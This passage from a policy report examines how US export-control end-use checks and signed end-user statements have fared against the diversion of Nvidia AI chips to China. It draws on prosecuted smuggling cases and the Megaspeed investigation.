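Staff shortages cannot explain the period without checks. BIS has two officer positions in Beijing and one in Hong Kong. The average BIS officer abroad did about 147 checks in fiscal year 2025, so three officers working at that rate would do about 440 a year. If BIS had the same three positions in 2022, each officer did about 21 checks that year, and the obvious difference between them and officers elsewhere was that China refused them access.

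Staff size matters more once China lets officers in. Even in 2023, the year with the most checks, the total was only a little over half of what three average officers would do, but China is large and visits there take more arranging than most. Language is another limit. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a former BIS official told House investigators that the bureau had one employee proficient in Mandarin during the official's time there. Officers who can't read Chinese warehouse records have to rely on interpreters, and analysts in Washington need the language to work out which buyers to visit.

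The Senate investigators noted that BIS could use its supplemental Ukraine funding for more checks related to Russia, but not for checks to counter Chinese diversion. A trade lawyer quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025) called BIS "chronically understaffed" and said it was also losing people.

BIS caused a small part of the shortage itself. Its officers never carried out the 23 missing checks, and its managers didn't know this until the auditors told them. The goods involved were worth about $1.75 million, less than eight AI servers at $227,000 each (the price in the alleged Thai scheme), so these checks could not have covered a large AI cluster. Still, the failure shows that a Chinese company could escape a visit without MOFCOM doing anything.

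The third cause is specific to AI chips. From October 2022, BIS required a license to export the most powerful ones to China, and its default was to refuse. Kendler pointed out that exporters generally don't apply for licenses they expect BIS to refuse. Without licensed sales, there were no licensed chips to verify.

Weaker chips went to China lawfully, including Nvidia's H20, which needed no license until BIS restricted it in 2025. BIS can also check sales that need no license, but an officer who found H20s in a Chinese data center would have had little to verify beyond restrictions on uses such as military ones. Smuggled H100s and Blackwells worried BIS most, and they appeared in American shipping records, if at all, with an address outside China. More officers in Beijing would not have found them without a tip, and MOFCOM has no obvious reason to help the United States look for them.

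### What the H200 licenses change

Since January 2026, BIS has considered H200 sales to China case by case, and each application includes detailed certifications about a particular buyer. If BIS approves the sale, an officer will have an address to visit, a quantity to count and certifications to compare with what is there. Officers could not make this kind of check in China on chips that BIS would not license.

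The number of checks looks manageable. BIS expects roughly 100 extra applications a year. If it made one visit for each, on top of the 174 checks of fiscal year 2024, its three officers would average about 91 checks each, still well below the worldwide average. But visits to data centers would take longer than most, and a Chinese company may be more reluctant to show an American official its customer contracts and access logs than its servers.

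Licensing also lets BIS make delays work against the buyer. Postponing a visit helps a dishonest buyer once the chips are in China, but it keeps the buyer waiting if they have not yet left the United States. BIS could refuse to decide on an H200 application until its officers had visited the data center, and any delay by MOFCOM would then hold up a Chinese company's order. BIS has not committed to this, and it makes few pre-license checks anywhere.

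BIS would have less leverage after delivery, but it could still refuse the buyer's next license. Refusing a license doesn't require a committee vote, as adding a company to the Entity List does. A refusal would matter a great deal to a Chinese cloud company that planned to buy H200s for several years, but very little to one that wanted a single large shipment.

### Hong Kong

The EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chip restrictions apply there too. But Hong Kong has its own customs service and a resident BIS officer, and checks there apparently continued while the mainland allowed none. The usual difficulty in Hong Kong is that an officer can reach the registered address but may find that the company isn't there, as happened in a case from the Russia audit, or find a freight forwarder whose goods left months ago.

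The 60-day policy does little about companies that disappear, because it applies to governments that block checks. BIS can immediately add a company that has disappeared to the Unverified List, but its owners can register a new one under another name. A combined total for Hong Kong and mainland China therefore obscures what the checks can establish. A hundred checks on Hong Kong trading companies may reveal where goods were diverted, but they provide almost no evidence of whether a data center in Shenzhen is using its chips as promised.

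### Is the threat still credible?

Estevez said in December 2022 that this was "not the first time we've seen such a change of attitude" from China, and that BIS would have to see how long it lasted. China had become more cooperative after the 1998 summit and again after the 2004 understanding, but each time it later restricted access. In August 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo went to China, set out American expectations for checks and agreed to a working group on export enforcement. She also rejected Chinese requests to loosen the technology controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023).

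Diaz Trade Law described the policy as still in force in 2026. Whether China still fears it depends on how likely BIS is to list a company and how much a listing would hurt.

The trade truce that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in October 2025 probably made the United States less likely to add a major Chinese company to the Entity List over a blocked visit. Such a listing could upset the truce, and China has ways to respond. Kendler told Congress in 2023 that BIS was concerned that China had restricted materials used in semiconductors solely to retaliate for American controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes recent American dealings over licensed chip sales as a break with the past practice of refusing to negotiate on such terms. If export controls are negotiable, MOFCOM may reasonably expect to bargain over a listing as well.

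The truce also seems to have weakened the effect of a listing, at least for a year. In September 2025, BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. According to the Federal Register, BIS suspended the rule from November 10, 2025, until November 9, 2026. The rule was due to return then unless BIS extended the suspension. BIS gave no reason in the notice, but it acted less than two weeks after the truce. Without the rule, a company that BIS lists because its government blocked a check can more easily keep buying American goods through an unlisted subsidiary.

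Other changes made listing more severe. BIS says it granted more than 2,100 licenses to companies on the Entity List under President Biden, most of them for sales to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. It granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. A Chinese company added to the list today can therefore expect to lose most of its direct American supply, which was not always true in 2022. BIS also kept using the list, adding 142 parties in 2025.

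It is hard to tell which effect is stronger. The Chinese companies that asked for checks in 2022 believed that BIS would carry out its threat, but Kurland's examples of companies that BIS had moved to the Entity List were all Russian. The truce cannot have caused the fall in checks between 2023 and 2024, which came before it. If China has become less cooperative since the truce, the first sign would be fewer mainland checks in 2025 or 2026, but BIS has not published those counts.

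## Do end-use statements hold up when intermediaries lie?

End-use statements did little to stop the lies known so far. In at least four of the five cases below, a buyer assured a seller that AI chips or servers were for a user outside China. Investigators or journalists later found some of the hardware in China or learned that the declared user was false. No seller is publicly known to have discovered this from the paperwork. Tips, payment records, a visit and some serial numbers exposed the buyers, usually after much of the hardware was gone. Signed statements have been much more useful to prosecutors, and one seller avoided a $170 million sale by checking what its buyer had signed.

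### Five cases

Only the Hao Global case has a confirmed guilty plea, although one defendant in the ALX case has probably pleaded guilty too. The other criminal charges are unproven, and the details of the Gigabyte sale come from Gigabyte itself.

| Case | User declared to the seller | Who relied on it | Quantity and value | What exposed it | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | An American company, then a Thai one | Lenovo | Over 7,000 H100s and H200s ordered, for about $160 million | Agents stopped one shipment; a tip led them to a warehouse | Owner and company pleaded guilty in October 2025; two other men pleaded not guilty |
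| Janford Realtor, Florida | Unclear | Unclear; one supplier allegedly took part | 400 A100s exported; 10 H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Unclear | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California | A Singaporean company | Supermicro | One invoice for $28.4 million; tens of millions of dollars in all | A visit, payment records and phones | Two people charged in August 2025; probably one guilty plea |
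| Aperia, Singapore | Companies in the Aperia Group | Dell, Supermicro and Asus | 917 servers resold, worth over $100 million | An anonymous tip | Five people and six companies charged; cases pending |
| Gigabyte rack, Shanghai | A Malaysian customer | Gigabyte | One rack with 72 Blackwell chips | Serial numbers in Chinese loan documents | No charges announced |

None of the declared users in the table needed an American license at the time, so the seller alone had to decide whether to believe the buyer.

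### What the sellers were told

Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, when he began buying chips while working out of a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. He acknowledged in writing that controlled products could not leave the United States without a license. The Wire China used court papers to identify the seller as Lenovo. Hsu bought 60 H100 baseboards (circuit boards that hold up to eight GPUs each) for $10.8 million and told Lenovo's compliance team they were for an American user, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. He then ordered 300 more baseboards for $55.6 million and named an AI company in Thailand as the user, although a Hong Kong logistics firm was behind the order.

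Lenovo called this a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court papers suggests that it took part. Selling chips to a Texan company inside the United States doesn't require an export license. But Lenovo could have found warning signs without Hsu's help. A company that had done no business for ten years was ordering about $160 million of chips, and a visit to its office would have raised questions. BIS didn't publish its list of red flags for AI chip sales until May 2025, the month the scheme ended, so Lenovo didn't have it when it approved the sales.

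The ALX case also involved an apparently false end user. Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang allegedly ran ALX Solutions, a company near Los Angeles that they founded shortly after the October 2022 chip controls. In 2023, ALX gave Supermicro an invoice for more than $28.4 million that named a customer in Singapore. An American official later found no such company at the stated address, according to Coinlive's *US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports*, which relays the court documents. Checking the address before the sale would probably have exposed the false customer.

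Aperia would have been harder to catch because the declared user was an operating company with a chief executive, a finance chief and a head of sales. The Singapore Police Force alleges in *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) that these three conspired to tell Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers they bought between November 2023 and February 2025. The charge sheets accuse the defendants of falsely promising to transfer the servers only to the authorized consignee or end users, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*.

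Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026) describes charges that Aperia International sold 917 servers to two other companies in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, or about one a week. A supplier that visited Aperia's offices would have found real staff. To catch the resales, it would have had to ask to see the servers or the company's sales records.

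The authorities have said only that the 917 servers may have contained Nvidia chips, so it is uncertain how many contained controlled ones. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* puts their value at more than $100 million, or roughly $109,000 each. H100 servers in a recent American case cost about $281,000 each, so some of Aperia's machines were probably less powerful. K. Shanmugam, then Singapore's home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that the servers had gone to Malaysia but that it was unclear whether they had stayed there. Singapore's investigation has not found that they reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

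Another defendant in the same investigation, Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would hold the servers and lease them to others. He faces fraud charges over that statement and over a claim that he was an employee of the company, which police say he controlled. Even if the leasing plan had been true, the statement would not have identified the people who were going to use the chips.

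Gigabyte's assurances were the most thorough of the five on paper, and its customer may have intended to keep its promises when it signed. On November 30, 2026, three days after Bloomberg's report on the GB300 rack in Shanghai, Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 but did not name the customer. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reports that Gigabyte had obtained all the required export permits and that the customer had signed agreements not to resell the rack to restricted destinations. The permits were presumably Taiwanese.

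The rack was a sample unit, and Gigabyte later made a few smaller shipments to the same customer. Gigabyte also told customers that they could not rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. It says it doesn't know how the rack got to Shanghai. The customer may have lied from the start, changed its mind or sold the rack to someone who broke their own promise. According to *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had earlier argued that a rack of this size and weight would be difficult to smuggle.

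The weakness in the Janford Realtor case was different because a supplier may have known about the scheme. Two of the four defendants owned this Florida company, which, according to the authorities, never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors allege that the group found buyers in China and ordered chips through Janford and another American company, Gerut (2025) reports in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*. One of the four, Brian Raymond, ran an Alabama distributor that allegedly supplied GPUs for the scheme. Gerut doesn't report what Janford told its other suppliers about the end user. If Raymond knew the destination, an end-use statement signed for his company would have been no safeguard, because he was the person supposed to check it.

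### How the lies came out

BIS agents stopped Hao Global's Thai order at the border in February 2025, detaining a shipment of 32 baseboards in Atlanta. The Wire China doesn't report what made them suspicious. Hsu then turned to a network of warehouses around New York. In early May, agents "received information" that pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse were bound for China. An undercover agent went there two days later, and BIS removed the chips.

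The smugglers apparently believed that thieves had taken the chips. A person linked to the Hong Kong logistics firm offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return, and a team came to inspect them before the money was paid. The people who came to claim the chips did not work for the American or Thai users named in the sales documents. In the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, prosecutors accuse Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, of telling inspectors not to mention China. Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who allegedly organized the relabelling of chips in the warehouses, have pleaded not guilty.

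Payments also contradicted the declared users. Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. On January 15, 2025, the Hong Kong firm wired Hsu $1.5 million, and two days later he paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount. Lenovo could see the payment from its Texan customer but not the customer's bank account. In the ALX case, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China*, investigators reviewed records of at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of those companies had paid ALX, which instead received payments from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a company in China in January 2024.

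Bank records are therefore strong evidence, but investigators usually get them only after they suspect someone. A seller can ask a new customer where its money comes from, but the customer can lie about that too. Investigators also usually get access to phones only after they have a suspect. Agents who searched the ALX office in 2025 found messages about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia, but by then the company had allegedly been exporting for almost three years.

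Singapore's police began investigating after an anonymous tip, while American investigators were looking into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through third countries. The Singapore police had investigated 22 people and companies by April 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). The alleged misstatements began in November 2023, about 15 months before the first charges. None of the three suppliers is reported to have raised the alarm in that time, although the police haven't identified the tipster, who could have worked for one of them.

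Gigabyte's rack came to light only because Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged it for a 96 million yuan loan (about $14 million), according to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China*. Once Gigabyte had the serial number, it used its sales records to identify the customer within days. But a serial number can expose diversion only if someone reads it in the wrong place. If the Shanghai company had bought the rack without a loan, Gigabyte might still be shipping to the same customer.

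Shipping documents can also be accurate and still mislead. Prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). He allegedly gave manufacturers false documents that named users in Malaysia and Singapore. The indictment describes 27 H100 servers, bought for about $7.6 million, whose packing list recorded a shipment to Kuala Lumpur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. A seller that asked for proof of delivery to Malaysia could have received a genuine document.

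### An order that a seller stopped

The alleged Thai scheme from the beginning of this report is the most encouraging case for end-use statements, because a company checked the statement and the chips never shipped. In October 2023, Tommy Shad English, who claimed to represent a Thai company, ordered 750 servers from an American hardware maker. Export controls applied to the chips in 600 of them. English signed certifications that the equipment was not for China.

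By January 2024 English had paid more than $20 million, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026). The company had a strong financial reason to accept the certifications. During its compliance review, English brought in two associates, and the company became concerned about one associate's links to China. It could not confirm a legitimate user in Thailand, and the order failed. In April 2024 English allegedly tried again with a second Thai company, an order for 500 servers and another signed End User Certification, but that order also failed.

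Lenovo also received an order for a supposed Thai user. As far as the court papers show, federal agents stopped those chips after the seller had released them. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Lenovo, because Hsu bought through an American company and his order was split into smaller transactions, and it isn't clear how much Lenovo checked. Still, both Lenovo and the hardware maker started with only a signed promise. The difference was that the hardware maker looked for the servers' supposed user and couldn't find one.

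The certifications were still useful as evidence. English, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly now face smuggling and export conspiracy charges over servers that never left the seller. The US Department of Justice cites the second certification alongside text messages in which the men allegedly discussed "fake" corporate niceties. Without a written claim about Thailand, they could more easily argue that they were only negotiating a purchase. All three are presumed innocent.

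### What a false signature is worth

The Aperia case in Singapore shows most clearly how much an end-use statement can add to a prosecution. Singapore's government says that it doesn't enforce export controls that other countries impose on their own, but that it acts against fraud, as Infobae reports. The police have therefore charged the defendants with lying to suppliers, not with sending servers to Malaysia, and each charge can bring up to 20 years in prison. The police don't know where the servers went, but they don't need to prove that any chips reached China. They can bring these charges only because Dell, Supermicro and Asus asked who the end user was.

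The alleged lie also let police charge the next buyers in the chain. On November 13, 2026, they charged Shi Bingzhe and the two companies that had bought Aperia's 917 servers with money laundering offenses, alleging that all three had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were proceeds of the fraud. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that Shi faces 41 charges, one for each transaction. He and the companies are due back in court on January 4, 2027. A lawyer for Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei Zhaolun, has called the charges against his client mistaken.

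In American cases, an end-use statement helps prove that a violation was willful, because it makes it harder for a smuggler to claim not to have known the rules. Hsu, for example, had acknowledged them in writing. A signed statement also gives the seller rights under its contract. Gigabyte has demanded an explanation from its Malaysian customer and says it will halt shipments and take legal action if it confirms a breach.

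How well the threat of prosecution deters people is much less certain. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told The Wire China that many smugglers are opportunists, such as owners of ordinary trading companies who discover that reselling GPUs is very profitable. A form is most likely to deter these people, because they have a business and a home to lose. It is less likely to deter someone who sets up a company to smuggle and has already accepted the risk.

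Actual punishments may be too light to deter lying. *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Chinese national admitted to a conspiracy involving chips worth "tens of millions of dollars". *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) gives the sentence for a similar plea, in June, as a year and a day in prison. The court, the charge and the value fit the ALX case, so the defendant was probably Geng or Yang. By comparison, Singapore's police allege that Wei put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds into a house worth S$55 million. Hsu could receive up to ten years. Ting-Wei Sun, who pleaded guilty in the separate Supermicro case in October 2026 (*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, The Indian Express), could also face a long sentence. Longer sentences might deter the opportunists.

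A seller that has collected signed end-use statements can show that it was deceived, as Lenovo did when it pointed to Hsu's falsified compliance assurances. That is a reasonable defense, and punishing every seller that believed a convincing lie would be unfair. But if a signed statement is enough to protect the seller, the seller has less reason to spend money checking whether the statement is true. Nvidia says that it sells mainly to well-known partners who work with it to ensure that sales comply. Grunewald pointed out that Nvidia could do "perfect due diligence" and still depend on a server maker that doesn't. Sellers have a legal duty to resolve red flags, but this limits the problem only if they notice some.

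The records also tend to stay in private files. Gigabyte knows who bought the rack, but the public doesn't, and by November 30 neither American officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted the company, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Malaysia's trade minister asked Nvidia the same day to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer records. His government had no copies of the promises Malaysian companies had made, so it could not check them.

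It is also unclear what Malaysia could do to a company that broke an end-use statement. Tom's Hardware reports that Malaysia has required permits to export advanced American AI chips since July 2025, before Gigabyte shipped the rack. But The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it has no specific law to stop the physical reexport of such chips. American law would treat an unlicensed reexport to China as a violation, but American prosecutors would have to get custody of the person responsible. Gigabyte has responded by planning deeper checks on buyers' origins and shareholders, which should catch more diversion than adding another clause against resale would.

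### The cases nobody sees

This evidence comes only from detected lies, so it can't show how often end-use statements are false. Sellers have presumably collected thousands of honest ones, which never make the news. Other false statements have gone undetected, and the cases here account for little of the smuggling Epoch AI estimates. Prosecutors estimate about $50 million of Hao Global's chips reached China. At the prices Hsu paid, that is about 2,200 chips, or 0.3 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents.

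The smugglers who get caught are probably not typical. Hsu worked from an empty office, Janford was a property company with no property deals, and ALX allegedly took payment directly from China. Someone with a real data center, a plausible customer list and a bank account in Singapore would be much less likely to attract attention. The known cases may make lies look easier to spot than they are, and a seller that trained its staff only on them could miss a better-prepared buyer.

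The public record is also biased in the other direction, because it misses many cases where statements may have worked. If a trader reads the certification and drops the plan for fear of prison, no one records it. The public also rarely hears when a seller's compliance staff turn down a suspicious order. The Thai orders are on record because prosecutors had enough messages and signatures to bring charges. Companies may have refused many other orders, and an estimate of what statements achieve would have to include those refusals.

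Random checks could measure how often end-use statements fail. But BIS would need to get the statements from the sellers, and for many of the sales in this section, nobody had to submit one.

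## Do on-site checks catch what the paperwork misses?

An on-site check can expose a simple lie that got past the seller, as in the ALX case, when an American official found no such company at the customer's address in Singapore. Checks work much less well on a real company with billions of dollars of servers in several countries. American and Singaporean officials visited one, Megaspeed, in June 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to it the same month. In November 2026 Singapore and Malaysia were still trying to find out whether its servers had gone elsewhere. In another case, prosecutors allege that smugglers staged servers for inspectors, which would have made a dishonest buyer look more trustworthy.

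### Two years of investigating Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and took its present name in March 2023. Its affiliates buy Nvidia servers, install them in leased data centers and rent out the computing power. In 2024 it had subsidiaries or majority stakes in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Australia and the United States, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

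The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official American account of the Megaspeed investigation. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing "suspicious activity" while monitoring possible chip diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement gives only the month for both the listing and the visit, so it's unclear whether Nvidia acted because of the visit, the records request or something it found itself.

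Singapore's police and customs service had already begun investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarizes an October 2025 New York Times investigation alleging that Megaspeed had either made its Nvidia processors available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. The distinction matters because making them available was generally lawful at the time. That December, Megaspeed said that inspections and reviews by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*.

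On November 12, 2026, Megaspeed said that it had cooperated with BIS inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance. Four days later, Commerce and Justice published their dates. On November 23, BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. That is a much weaker claim than saying they had diverted anything. BIS also didn't specify the products or recipients, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous", and Megaspeed denies all wrongdoing, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary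 over suspected AI chip smuggling*. Nobody had announced charges against Megaspeed by late November.

### What could the June visit settle?

The visit could show whether Megaspeed was a working business and who ran it, which the company's filings showed only in part. The executive whom the officials interviewed had left the board in November 2023, and by 2026 the only registered director was someone else. The filings weren't necessarily false, because a chief executive doesn't have to be a director. But Singapore's police later gave the executive a stern warning for understating her role. They found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offense over the server declarations.

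The visit was less suited to finding the servers, because Speedmatrix, a Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed, keeps its servers in rented data centers in Malaysia, where Singaporean police have no powers. Commerce and Justice have not announced whether the officers saw any servers, how many they expected to find or how BIS rated the check. Singapore's home affairs ministry called the visit a shipment verification check, according to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026), so the officers probably had particular shipments in mind. BIS may also have visited other sites, since Megaspeed refers to "inspections" in the plural.

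Checking every server would have taken one officer months. Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. An eight-GPU H100 server cost about $281,000 in the Earthmade case, and at that price $4.6 billion would buy roughly 16,400 servers containing 131,000 GPUs. Megaspeed also bought other products, so this only indicates the scale. An officer who took two minutes to read each server's serial number would need about 546 hours, or 68 eight-hour days, plus travel between countries. A random sample would take far less time, if officers had a complete list to draw it from.

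Even if officers had found every server, they would not have learned who was using them. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites an unnamed source who said Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies around $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity. BIS now claims that a data center already needed a license before November 2026 if one Chinese company used more than half its computing power. If courts accept that, Alibaba's share of each data center's computing power could decide whether Megaspeed broke the rules. Officers would have to get that figure from contracts and access logs.

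### Stopping sales without finding the servers

Nvidia could stop selling to Megaspeed immediately because a company can refuse a customer without proving anything. Prosecutors have to prove a crime, and a committee of several departments has to approve an Entity List addition. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that a supplier can cut off a customer without a notice in the Federal Register. But this means nobody else gets a warning. Another supplier that checked its customers against the government's lists would have found nothing about Megaspeed until November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision. That month, Megaspeed's website still described the company as an Nvidia Cloud Partner.

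Nvidia hardware apparently kept arriving after Nvidia's decision. The Business Times cites a trade record of an Nvidia GPU baseboard shipment that reached Speedmatrix on November 18, 2025. Reuters found records that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026, from suppliers that included a Gigabyte subsidiary. These records don't prove that anyone defied Nvidia, because suppliers may have sold the goods before June 2025 and some could be spare parts. But Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so its decision could stop all new supply only if those companies followed it too.

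Neither Nvidia nor BIS had much control over the servers Megaspeed already had. Nvidia had sold the chips and couldn't demand them back. Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. If so, most of Megaspeed's purchases probably needed no American license, and BIS had no license conditions that let it demand regular inventories.

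An earlier Entity List addition would have given BIS more control. A listing requires a license for transfers within a country as well as for exports, so Speedmatrix could not lawfully have passed its servers to another Malaysian company without American permission. A listing could not have brought back anything already in China. The Financial Times reported that officials had considered a listing but delayed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated national security warnings, MeriTalk reports. Investigators sometimes avoid a public listing so they don't alert a suspect, but that can hardly explain the delay, since BIS had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive.

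### Malaysia's visits and Indonesia's empty racks

Malaysia's trade ministry also sent officials to data centers that Speedmatrix used. In December 2025, Megaspeed cited Malaysian inspections as evidence that it had done nothing illegal. On November 13, 2026, the ministry said its visits were regular monitoring and "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared", and it warned companies not to misrepresent their dealings with government agencies. The ministry was still working with the customs department to find out whether chips had left Malaysia again.

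If officials inspect a company and find nothing wrong, the company can easily claim that they cleared it. Governments could make this harder by telling the company in writing what the officials checked, including how many serial numbers, if any.

The Malaysian officials may have had little to compare the servers with. Malaysia doesn't require a permit to import AI chips, so the ministry had no permit records of what should have been in the building. Customs declarations could supply some of this information. Without such records, an official who found 500 servers running normally couldn't tell whether there had once been 1,000. The ministry can use its records of export permits, which Malaysia introduced in July 2025, to judge whether a later shipment out of the country was lawful.

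The report from Indonesia is more dramatic but has weaker support. According to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026), police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request. They reportedly found no GPUs, and the server racks there seemed never to have been unpacked or used. The newspaper relied on one senior Indonesian official, who spoke anonymously. One police general declined to comment and another didn't reply. NDTV's version, from Reuters, cites The Straits Times and adds no second source for the search, so the report is unconfirmed.

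If the report of empty racks is accurate, its meaning depends on where the racks were. The subsidiary works out of another company's office in South Jakarta and also rents space in an industrial estate about 45 kilometers east of the city. The report describes a search of the office, but the newspaper also asked police about a search at the industrial estate. Empty racks would be much more suspicious in a data center that the company had named as the destination of its H100s than in an office, where nobody would expect to find thousands of GPUs. Police could find out whether the company had named the searched site by comparing the declared delivery addresses with the imports that Reuters found. The unnamed official also alleged that much of Megaspeed's hardware went on to China, but the newspaper cites no documents for this.

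### When the host has prepared

A visit can also mislead if the host has prepared for it. In the 2026 Supermicro indictment, prosecutors allege that participants in a scheme to divert servers to China staged servers for inspectors. Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Contractor Ting-Wei Sun has pleaded guilty, but his plea doesn't prove the allegations against anyone else.

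If the staging happened, the inspections did more than miss the diversion. A clean result would have given the seller a reason to keep shipping. How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how easily a diverter could pass. Suppose that *d* is the chance, before the visit, that a buyer is diverting chips, *p* is the chance that a diverting buyer passes, and *q* is the chance that an honest buyer passes. After a clean visit, the chance that the buyer is diverting is:

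*dp* ÷ (*dp* + (1 − *d*)*q*)

Assume that *d* is 20 percent and *q* is 95 percent, since an honest buyer may occasionally fail through poor records. If a diverter can't prepare and passes 30 percent of the time, a clean visit reduces the suspicion to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.76), or about 7 percent. If it can prepare and passes 90 percent of the time, the suspicion falls only from 20 to 19 percent. The inputs are invented, but the table also shows what a second visit adds if the results of the two visits are independent:

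| Type of visit | Chance that a diverter passes | Suspicion after one clean visit | Suspicion after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverter cannot prepare | 30% | 7% | 2% |
| Diverter can prepare | 90% | 19% | 18% |

Repeating a visit that the host can prepare for adds almost nothing. A second visit would add even less than the table suggests, because a host that fooled the first inspectors would probably use the same method again.

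### Inspections by the sellers

Nvidia and the server makers have some advantages over BIS as inspectors. They have serial numbers and sales records, they can make site access a condition of sale, and their engineers know what a working data center looks like. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its internal review of Megaspeed had found no evidence of diversion. The strength of that finding depends on how many servers Nvidia checked and who selected them. The finding is hard to reconcile with the "no sell" listing six months earlier, although Nvidia may have stopped selling as a precaution when Commerce asked for its records.

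Sellers have mixed incentives to look for diversion. Diversion can bring penalties, a scandal and stricter rules for all their customers. But finding it means losing a customer, and Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg. Nvidia also had a part in the business relationship it was reviewing. In 2022, before the United States restricted chip sales to China, it introduced Alibaba to the executive who later ran Megaspeed, according to a report by The Information cited in Hindustan Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia knew its client.

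The legal standard of knowledge may discourage thorough checks. A seller that discovers diversion can no longer lawfully continue as before, but prosecutors will usually find it harder to prove that a seller deliberately avoided finding out. A manager who wants to keep a customer may therefore prefer a short visit that produces a reassuring photograph to a full count of the hardware. An inspection team that reports to the people who profit from a sale may also not be free to challenge it, as the indictment's charges against a co-founder of a server maker suggest.

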